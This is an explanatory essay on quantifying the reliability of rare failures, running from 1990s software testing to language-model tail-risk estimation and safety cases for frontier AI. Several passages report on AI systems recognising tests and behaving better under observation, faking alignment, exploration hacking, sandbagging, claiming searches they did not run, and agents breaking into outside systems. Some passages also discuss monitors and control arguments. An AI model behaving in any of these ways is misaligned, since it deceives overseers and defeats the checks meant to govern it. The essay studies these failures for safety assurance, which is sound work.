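In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. Butler and Finelli looked for a way around this problem and concluded that there wasn't one.

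Programmers can try to save time by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli describe, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The later bugs take so long to find because the frequent ones appear early. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers can't simply count failure-free hours from before the repair as evidence that the repaired program is reliable.

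Testing faster than real time helps with some systems. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it this way saves little time.

Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and build a system that fails only if all three versions do. If each version failed in one hour out of a thousand, independently of the others, all three would fail together in one hour out of a billion. But some inputs are hard for every team, and Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which the gain was much smaller than independence would imply. Measuring how often the versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring how often the whole system fails.

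### What the assessor already believed

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record is worth to someone with almost no prior opinion about a program. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a thousand hours without failure, a program therefore has a 50 percent chance of running another thousand without failure, and only about a one in a million chance of running another billion. An assessor who starts with a stronger belief in the program can end up more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the initial belief. In one of their examples, an assessor who wants to conclude from a thousand-hour test that the program will probably run for a million hours has to believe roughly that before the test begins.

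That belief needs its own evidence, such as a developer's record with similar products. If we start with no opinion about the developer and its last ten products all met the standard, the chance that the next one will is 11 in 12. This is encouraging, but it leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the product won't meet the standard, which is far from one in a billion. A proof or a simple design might justify more confidence, so people combine test results with other arguments in a safety case.

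Assessors also find it hard to put their beliefs into numbers. A full Bayesian calculation needs a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people have opinions that detailed. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two beliefs from the assessor. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the method then uses the most pessimistic result from all the priors that agree with those beliefs.

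Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a program has no faults, and has no opinion about how often it fails if it does have faults. The program then completes 10,000 runs without failing. The prior that makes a failure in the next 10,000 runs most likely puts all of the other 50 percent on a failure rate of about one in 11,300. A much more frequent failure would probably have appeared in the tests, and a much rarer one probably wouldn't appear in the next 10,000 runs. Even with this prior, there is an 83 percent chance that the next 10,000 runs all succeed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out worst cases of this kind.

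The method makes modest claims easier to defend, but it doesn't remove the need for testing. If people will use the program for a million times as many runs as they tested, the worst case in this example falls back to almost exactly 50 percent, where the assessor started.

These calculations usually assume that test runs are independent. Ten thousand nearly identical tests provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent ones, and researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference to allow for doubt about independence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) also notes that conservative Bayesian inference has been used to assess autonomous vehicles.

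### Twelve failures seen once

People who test a complicated system usually see failures, often of many kinds, and want to know how likely they are to meet a kind they haven't seen. Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good estimated this chance by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs, a method Good published in 1953. If testers saw 12 kinds of failure exactly once in 10,000 runs, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about 0.12 percent.

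If we shuffle the 10,000 runs, the last one shows a kind of failure absent from the other 9,999 only if it is one of the 12 runs whose kind of failure occurred only once. The chance of that is 12 in 10,000, and the chance that one more run would show a new kind of failure is almost the same.

A team can use this estimate for the unlisted remainder rather than guess, as the students and mechanics did for their "other" branch. The estimate is approximate, because another 10,000 runs might easily have produced 7 or 18 such kinds. The testers also have to decide what counts as a kind. If they treat every crash as unique, the estimate becomes the chance of any crash.

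The estimate covers how often new kinds of failure will occur but not how bad they will be. The 12 kinds might all be harmless formatting errors, while the next new kind might be the release of a patient's medical records. A catastrophe with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening on each run would account for less than a millionth of the 0.12 percent, so testers would get practically the same estimate whether or not it was possible.

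### Behaviour too rare to sample

Rare failures matter for language models because people use the models so much. If users send a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, they will get one harmful answer a day on average. Developers would need three million clean tests to show that the rate was no higher than that, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate it from fewer tests.

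Researchers can estimate the rate of a rare failure by making it more common and then correcting for the increase, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and an altered version gives it once in five. The altered version gives that answer 2,000 times as often, so researchers count each occurrence as 1/2,000 of a failure. In 500 tries of the altered version they would see about 100 occurrences, which count as 0.05 failures, or a rate of one in 10,000. They can calculate the correction because a language model assigns a probability to every answer it might give.

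Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made the altered versions by changing the models' internal activity so that the models refused less often. They could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. They also showed that checking a single answer to each request can be misleading. They sent 313 harmful requests to one version of the Llama model, and 1.6 percent produced something harmful when they took only the top answer, but 74 percent did so at least once when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

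Small changes in wording had large effects. When the Phi-4 model was asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion. For a rewording with the same meaning, it was 1.5 in a thousand. The first figure deserves little trust, since the researchers could check their estimates only against 10,000 ordinary samples. But even if the result is only roughly right, a test of one wording is poor evidence about the others.

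Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if the altered process never produces the failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared importance sampling with a method that doesn't require any observed failures. They used very small models and asked how often random text would make a model choose a particular next token. The true rates, which they measured with 4.3 billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

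One of Wu and Hilton's methods searched for text that made the model produce the token, then applied the importance-sampling correction. Another recorded the model's internal activity, split each record into two parts, and recombined parts from different records as if they were independent. With 65,000 records, this gives more than four billion combinations. Searching worked better overall, but both beat ordinary sampling.

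In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and tokens and found that the searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Recombining the records gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Their own method reaches a rare event through a series of more likely steps. For example, nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance give a combined chance of one in a billion. This method was less biased but more erratic, and some of its estimates were far too low.

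A mistaken estimate of zero is the worst error for a safety argument, because it looks like good news. Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors of catastrophic risks may prefer a method that tends to overestimate. In all these studies, someone had to specify the bad output in advance, so the estimates cover unknown causes of that output but not unknown kinds of failure.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

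Developers also need to know about queries they haven't tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad answer, then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as they tried more queries.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries gets a bad answer once in 10⁸ tries, and the worst of 1,000 gets one once in 10⁴. The exponent has halved while the number of queries grew tenfold. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will succeed once in 100 tries, and the worst of 100,000 once in ten. Jones and colleagues fitted a line of this kind to the ten highest probabilities in each test and extended it. The errors depended on what they were forecasting:

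| Forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Probability that the worst query gets a specific harmful answer | Within a factor of 10 in 72% of cases, but a factor of about 50 on average |
| Share of queries that often draw out a harmful keyword | A factor of 6 to 7 |
| Chance of at least one specific harmful answer in a whole deployment, from 1,000 test queries | A factor of about 20 |
| Highest chance of a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question | 5 percentage points |

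The averages in the first three rows are on a logarithmic scale. In the first row, about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error.

The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times as large as the tests. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the method could reach that far by extending the line on their graph only slightly, but they haven't tested this, and a short distance on a logarithmic graph can represent a large change in the real world.

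*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) analyses how a forecast can fail badly when deployment includes a rare, dangerous kind of task that the test missed. The forecast then reflects only the common tasks, so it underestimates the worst outcome, which comes from the rare ones. More test queries help only if some of them include the dangerous kind.

### Does the test resemble real use?

The reasoning so far depends on tests being a fair sample of how people will use the system. They are not a fair sample if an attacker searches for bad inputs, as in the example of the one-kilobyte program. Even without an attacker, the same software can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that operating systems fail much more often at some sites than at others, and in 1993 they knew of no way to convert a failure rate from one setting to another.

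Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested the assumption for chatbots in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took conversations that users had had with one model, removed identifying details, and had a newer model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and compared the rates with the newer model's rates after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

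Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test software and the software real users had. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

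Overall, the simulation predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave about as well as simply assuming the same rates as its predecessor, because many rates hardly changed. The simulation was more useful for the 11 rates that changed by at least half, where it beat that assumption eight times. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10 percent.

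### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from each group of traditional tests, and mistook only 5.38 percent of real conversations for tests. It could recognize many tests just from exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py".

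A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one while taking it. In tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. A model can also notice a test without changing its behaviour, although a monitor judged that this awareness affected GPT-5.2's decisions more often in the traditional tests than in simulated conversations.

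Suppose the worst case, in which a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Then only the tests it doesn't recognise provide evidence about real use. If it recognises 98.9 percent of 10,000 tests, 110 remain, and by the rule of three a clean record shows only that the failure rate in real use is below 3 in 110, or 2.7 percent. The bound would be 0.03 percent if the model recognised none of the tests. If it recognises all of them, a clean record gives no bound, however many tests the developers run.

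Simulated conversations are much harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified them as tests at most 2.6 times as often as it did real conversations, so at most about 14 percent of the time. At least 8,600 of 10,000 tests would then count, and the bound would be about 0.035 percent, almost as low as if the model recognised none. This still assumes that the tests it recognises are no more dangerous than the others. If a model recognises the tests that offer the best opportunities for harm, the remaining 8,600 could show no failures only because they offer poorer opportunities.

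Realistic tests are harder to build for agents that use tools, because an unreleased agent with access to live systems could do the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' replies, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code and read-only access to network services. A third model, asked to choose between a real record and an imitation, picked the imitation 49.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. But the original conversations came from people using older models, so replaying them could miss failures that arise when a new model can do things nobody had asked an older one to do.

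## How does a safety case combine these arguments?

Engineers rarely have one argument that covers a whole system. They may have a proof about one component, a clean test record for another and a list of answered scenarios for the rest. Somebody has to decide whether these together show that the system is safe, and a safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that other people can check it.

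Safety cases come from British industry. Regulators used to specify designs, and a company complied with the law by following them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that this gave companies too little reason to examine the dangers of their own systems. Under the new approach, a company had to argue that its own plant was safe, and reviewers presumed the plant was unsafe until the argument convinced them otherwise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use to the nuclear industry in 1965. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and four years later British regulations required offshore operators to write safety cases.

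### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts from a top claim about what the system will not do. In a sketch by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, the top claim is that an AI model has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The claim holds only in a stated context. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant reports suspicious activity to staff. The sketch also allows for some further training and a year of improvement in the prompts and software that people use with the model. Beyond those allowances, the developer has to write a new case.

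Nobody can directly check the claim that a catastrophe cannot happen, so the developer breaks it into sub-claims until each one is specific enough to support with evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) mainly uses two kinds of inference to do this. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. For example, a developer might argue that a model poses no hacking risk because it can't help with any of five kinds of attack. Substitution replaces a claim with one that is easier to check. For example, instead of showing that a model can't help attack a real power station, the developer might show that it fails at practice problems.

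Each inference needs its own supporting claim. A decomposition works only if the parts cover the whole, and a substitution works only if the practice problems are a good guide to the real ones. A careful developer also records defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence.

### An AI system at the chemical plant

Suppose an AI system takes over the chemical plant with 50 valves and an interlock. It chooses the valve commands and writes messages to the operators, who work three shifts a day. The top claim is that, over one year at this plant, the chance that the AI system's actions kill someone is below one in 10,000. A short safety case might look like this:

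| Sub-claim | Support | What the support covers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system can cause harm only through a valve command or a message | Its computer has only two outgoing connections | Every scenario | Nobody adds another connection |
| No commands mix the explosive chemicals through valves A and B | A proof about the interlock | Every sequence of commands | The interlock knows the valves' true positions and handles one command at a time |
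| No leak of toxic gas is deadly | The plant holds too little of it | Every leak | The stock stays below its limit |
| No other commands kill anyone | The interlock blocks 40 dangerous combinations that engineers found | Only the 40 on the list | The engineers found them all |
| No message leads an operator to do something deadly | 30,000 simulated shifts without a dangerous message | Every cause of a dangerous message, if testers would notice it | Real shifts resemble the simulated ones |

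Written this way, the case shows where to spend effort. Only the fourth row rests on a list of scenarios, so a critic should look there for omissions. The fifth row covers unknown causes but gives a weak bound. By the rule of three, 30,000 clean shifts show that the chance of a dangerous message is below one in 10,000 per shift. Over a year of 1,095 shifts, the chance of at least one such message could be as high as 10 percent. That is about a thousand times the limit in the top claim, although not every dangerous message would kill someone. To show by testing alone that the chance is below one in 10,000 per year, the developer would need about 33 million clean shifts.

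Changing the design would be easier. If the system can send only 20 fixed messages, engineers can read them all instead of having to predict everything a language model might write. They still have to check when the system may send each one, because a false "tank empty" message could be deadly.

The top claim holds only if every row holds, so the rows' allowances for error add up. If three of the rows each allow a one in 10,000 chance of a death, the total could be three in 10,000, and the top claim would fail the one in 10,000 limit that each row meets. The rows can also fail together, because two of them rely on the interlock and one fault in it could undermine both.

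### The robber and the diamond

*Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sorts the arguments a developer might make about an AI system into four groups, and explains them by asking how we might know that a robber won't steal a diamond:

- **Inability:** the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, so the diamond is safe wherever he is.
- **Control:** the robber is in jail, and in the same way a developer relies on restrictions and monitoring that would stop an AI system even if it tried to cause harm.
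- **Trustworthiness:** the robber could take the diamond but reliably obeys the law.
- **Deference:** a security manager whose judgment we have reason to trust says the diamond is safe. For AI, the manager is another AI system, at least as reliable as the people who would otherwise decide.

Inability and control arguments both start with a red team, a group that looks for ways to cause a catastrophe with the system. Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team will miss some dangerous strategies. The developer therefore has to argue that the red team is about as good at finding them as the people, or AI systems, that might use them. This replaces a claim about all possible scenarios with an easier one about the scenarios that somebody is likely to find. The replacement is sensible when the opponents are criminals with known resources, but much weaker when the opponent is an AI system that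 can plan better than the red team.

A trustworthiness argument could cover far more scenarios, because a system that never pursues harm won't pursue it by a route nobody listed. But a developer has to show that good behaviour in tests continues in new situations and on inputs too rare to appear in the tests. One approach is to argue that the system would cause a catastrophe only if it were faking good behaviour while waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave, and then to show that it isn't faking. Another is to examine the system's internal workings to find out whether it represents its own actions as harmful. Clymer and colleagues think both will probably need fundamental advances in research. Deference to an AI adviser depends on trustworthiness too, because someone has to show that the adviser is honest before relying on its advice.

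They expect developers to move through the four groups in order as AI improves. An AI system that could do half of a large economy's mental work would probably also be able to earn money and copy itself across the internet, so nobody could call it incapable. A safety case can prepare for that change by offering alternatives. Clymer and colleagues give an example based on a rule that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had adopted. In outline:

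probably safe = can't copy itself without help OR (nobody can steal it AND its actions are well monitored)

When the first condition fails, the developer needs both of the others.

### Too weak to help a hacker

Goemans and colleagues worked out a detailed inability argument, which a developer would use to show that a model is too weak to add much to the danger of cyberattacks. They first divide attacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones, which don't. These two categories cover every attack.

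For conventional attacks, the developer lists combinations of an attacker, a method and a target. One attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit a weakness in vital infrastructure like a water supply. The model would be dangerous if it let this person perform as well as someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience.

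Evaluators use capture-the-flag exercises rather than attacking a real water company. In each exercise, a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. Suppose non-experts with a search engine solve 10 of 100 exercises, and people with one to three years' experience solve 40. If non-experts who also have the model solve 15, the developer can claim that the model doesn't bring a beginner up to the level of a junior professional. Evaluators have to show that they got the model's best performance, by trying many prompts, giving it tools and training it on worked examples. They must also rule out that the model deliberately did badly.

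The conclusion depends on a large assumption, that the tests represent every relevant risk. The developer's list has to include the important attacks, but governments may keep some methods secret. Goemans and colleagues would test at least the "easiest" attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This inference is less reliable for AI systems than for people, who usually learn simple things first, because an AI system can fail a beginner's exercise and still do something that experts find difficult.

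The exercises also have to predict success in real attacks. An evaluator under commercial pressure may choose exercises that the model does badly on, and volunteers in a study may try less hard than criminals. Finally, the argument only holds if somebody has thought of every way the exercises could mislead. Goemans and colleagues assume this without evidence, and also assume that they have identified all the main reasons a test might understate what the model can do.

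Nobody can write exercises for novel attacks, so the developer promises to watch for them, revise the safety case and take the model offline if necessary. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches this evidence directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, without an argument to connect them. This gap matters because good monitoring shows that people may notice a new kind of attack, not that the model can't carry one out. The developer is planning to learn from accidents, which works only if the first accident is survivable.

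Goemans and colleagues admit that harm could spread faster than anyone can respond, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. Withdrawing a model also won't help much if people have already downloaded it. They call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases". They also decline to put a number on acceptable risk, because nobody can yet turn test scores into a reliable probability of harm. A developer who adopted the target of one in 10 million per year would therefore have no good way to show that a model met it.

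### Two AI systems in a debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines an argument that a developer could try to make about a model too capable for an inability argument. The example is an AI agent that does research for an AI company and could sabotage it by reporting false results. The agent works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, does work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

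People may not be able to tell whether such work is correct, so the company trains the model through debates. One debater defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A simulation of human judgment helps to settle the debate, and the company designs the rewards so that each debater does best by being honest. The safety case then makes four claims:

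1. Training has taught the model to debate about as well as it can.
2. A model that debates this well makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small while the model is in use, because the company keeps training it.
4. So few mistakes can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The first three claims limit mistakes of every kind, so nobody has to list the ways an agent might sabotage research. For the fourth, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues assume that every mistake does as much damage as it can. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions before the reset and at most one in 1,000 is bad, which allows it two bad actions. If no two actions are enough to escape or ruin the project, the agent can't do either, whatever its goals. But if one action is enough, a low error rate gives little protection. The argument therefore suits an agent in a sealed data centre much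 better than one that controls a power grid.

The first claim is the weakest part. A model might avoid trying strategies that training would reward, such as making a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about them. Training can't strengthen a strategy that the model never tries, so the model could stop improving at debate well before it reached its best. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues don't know how to rule it out, which they call a major gap. They think it is the main way the first claim could fail, but say this is mostly a hunch.

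The second claim has problems too. A dishonest debater might win with an argument whose flaw would take either side far too long to find. A newer form of debate may prevent this, but it works only if small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the outcome, and the sketch leaves a blank where the evidence for this should go. The human judgments could also contain systematic errors that the debaters learn to exploit.

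Even this argument depends partly on a list. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues name three ways in which a debate could fail to find the truth even if every branch were explored. To show that there are no others, they would rely on evidence that people had searched hard enough for more. They conclude that nobody can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

### The Nimrod's safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had recently written a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that they had done the work badly and left many of the hazards unresolved. People involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm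 this.

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, thinks this danger is built into the method. People who have to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias, so they tend to look for evidence that it is safe and to read ambiguous evidence as support.

Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases" to make people concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues would keep the safety case and have outside experts write a risk case against it, so that officials hear both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. This is a fair correction of the history but a weak objection to the proposal by Clymer and colleagues. Outside experts whose job is to attack the safety case have a reason to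 find its faults, while a company that renames its own document has the same incentives as before.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies how to control untrusted AI systems, doubts that AI companies would produce rigorous safety cases if very capable AI arrives within a few years. He also worries that writing safety cases would distort how people inside the companies think about risk, and would rather the companies concentrated on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk. That is true of a good safety case, but it doesn't answer Greenblatt's worry, which is about the cases companies will write when they are rushing to release a product.

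Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have borrowed the form of a safety case without most of the engineering behind it. In other industries, engineers analyse hazards before they build anything, try to eliminate each one, reduce those they can't eliminate, and keep a log of the hazards until the system goes out of service. Many AI safety cases instead start with a finished model and argue that tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it passed its test flights. For AI, comparable decisions include what to leave out of the training data and whether to build a model whose reasoning people can't read.

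This criticism seems right, and acting on it would bring methods such as data filtering into the safety case. But it wouldn't solve the problem of unlisted dangers. In their example, Feakins and colleagues claim that a system won't have a catastrophic impact, and support the claim by examining two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Examining these hazards from design to retirement is better than examining them once, but it doesn't rule out a catastrophe from some other hazard.

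They also recommend the British rule that companies reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop when further safety would cost grossly more than it is worth. The rule works for a factory, but it gives less guidance if the possible harm is human extinction, since almost any cost could then seem worth paying.

There is also little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl, Sett and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but many people who worked on the Nimrod presumably thought so too.

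### Looking for reasons to doubt

One way to counter confirmation bias is to build the safety case around reasons it might be wrong. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed a method for this in the 2010s called eliminative argumentation. It follows the philosopher Francis Bacon's idea that we should gain confidence in a claim by ruling out reasons it might be false, rather than by collecting examples that agree with it. The team writing the case looks for such reasons, called defeaters, at every point in the argument and tries to eliminate each one.

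Take the claim that the AI system at the chemical plant won't send a deadly message, which rests on 30,000 clean simulated shifts. A defeater can attack it in three ways:

- The claim may be false. An operator at a similar plant may already have followed a dangerous message.
- The evidence may be bad. Testers may have missed dangerous messages that looked routine.
- The inference may not follow. The system may have recognised the simulated shifts and behaved better in them.

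The team can investigate the second defeater by hiding 50 dangerous messages among the ordinary ones. If testers notice only 10 of the 50, they probably also missed most of any real dangerous messages. The clean record then counts as 6,000 shifts instead of 30,000, and the bound rises from one in 10,000 per shift to one in 2,000. A team that only wanted to confirm the claim would have had no reason to run this experiment.

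The method makes omissions easier to look for. A disaster could happen only if some claim or inference in the argument failed, so the team can ask how each one could fail. Asking "How could the computer get a third connection?" might lead someone to think of a technician's laptop, which might not have come up in a general discussion of how the plant could explode.

The list of defeaters can still be incomplete. Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified, such as seven out of nine. This does not mean the claim has a 78 percent chance of being true, because one of the two remaining defeaters may be fatal. A team could also raise the score by splitting an easy defeater into several. People who want to finish the document have the same reason to leave out difficult defeaters as difficult scenarios, so outsiders should also help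 look for them. Goemans and colleagues list several defeaters without resolving them, and ask for research on how to deal with defeaters systematically and decide which matter most.

### What AI companies do

Before 2026, most companies' safety rules depended on which dangerous abilities a model had. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, rates a model "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development as well. A developer can follow such a framework without having a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues point out that a safety case also has to explain why following the framework is enough to keep the risk acceptable.

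OpenAI tightened its rules after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that the documents could soon be as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

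The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* summarizes the guidelines, under which developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating and track how often models recognize tests. Developers should also use versions of the model still in training to attack their own sandboxes, the sealed environments where models train. They should keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, and set up monitoring that can automatically pause a run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

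These measures are useful and begin to answer the complaint that AI safety cases ignore development, but they are mostly a list of good practices. To make a safety case, OpenAI would also have to argue that a model trained under these rules can't cause a catastrophe, or is very unlikely to. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi thought the guidelines would be a huge improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full, but wasn't sure they would be enough.

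OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews at three stages. A model starts in sealed research environments, then goes to OpenAI's employees, and then to the public, and it has to pass a review before each move. During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's aims, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, and it trains its frontier models without live internet access. It tests the containment by having its strongest models try to break out. As the model gains wider access, the argument for safety has to rely more on alignment. This amounts to a different safety case for each stage, based mostly on control at first and increasingly on trustworthiness.

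OpenAI says its layers of protection reduce its dependence on any one of them. That is true only if the layers don't fail for the same reason, which is what happened to the five cooling systems at Browns Ferry. For instance, a model that can recognize and deceive a monitor might also be better at passing alignment tests. The reviews OpenAI describes, by its own safety group and a committee of its foundation's board, are less independent than a trial with an outside prosecutor.

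On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems. The first limit would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A limit based on such a general measure has an advantage over a list of dangerous abilities, because it could apply before anyone had identified a particular one. It wouldn't establish which safeguards were sufficient, so developers would still need an argument for that.

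Anthropic has published reports that come closer to a full safety case. In October 2025, it released a pilot report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the organizations that used it in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and broadly agreed with the conclusion, though not with all of the reasoning. Outside reviewers partly address confirmation bias, but they depend on the company for much of the information they need.

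### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to society. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can comply. Companies that sign it must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, similar to a safety case, explaining why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would stop being valid. They must look for a range of risks, always including four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

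California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires less. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outsiders took part in it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable one that involves particular kinds of event, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. A company can therefore comply without discussing dangers that nobody has foreseen.

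Neither law requires an official to accept a company's argument before the company releases a model, though the European authorities can order it to restrict or withdraw the model afterwards. By contrast, the operator of a British nuclear plant needs the regulator's permission before it starts up a new reactor.

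## What if the safety argument is itself wrong?

A regulator can check a safety case carefully and still approve a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how this possibility affects very small probabilities. When analysts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they are assuming that their own argument is sound. The chance that it contains a serious mistake may be far larger than one in a billion, so the overall probability has to include both cases:

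chance of catastrophe = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening:

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the analysts' figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a lower figure from the same argument would barely reduce the total. If the analysts had calculated one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. Even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible would only reduce the first term to zero.

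*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the LHC below 10⁻⁴⁰. That may be the risk if the physics is right. The total risk is that low only if the chance that the physics is wrong, multiplied by the chance of disaster in that case, is also below 10⁻⁴⁰.

Doubt about the argument matters much less for ordinary risks. Adding 0.001 percentage points to a risk of 10 percent barely changes it, but adding the same amount to a risk of 0.001 percent doubles it. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the analysts think, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, and it can be too low by far more than that.

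### How often do arguments fail?

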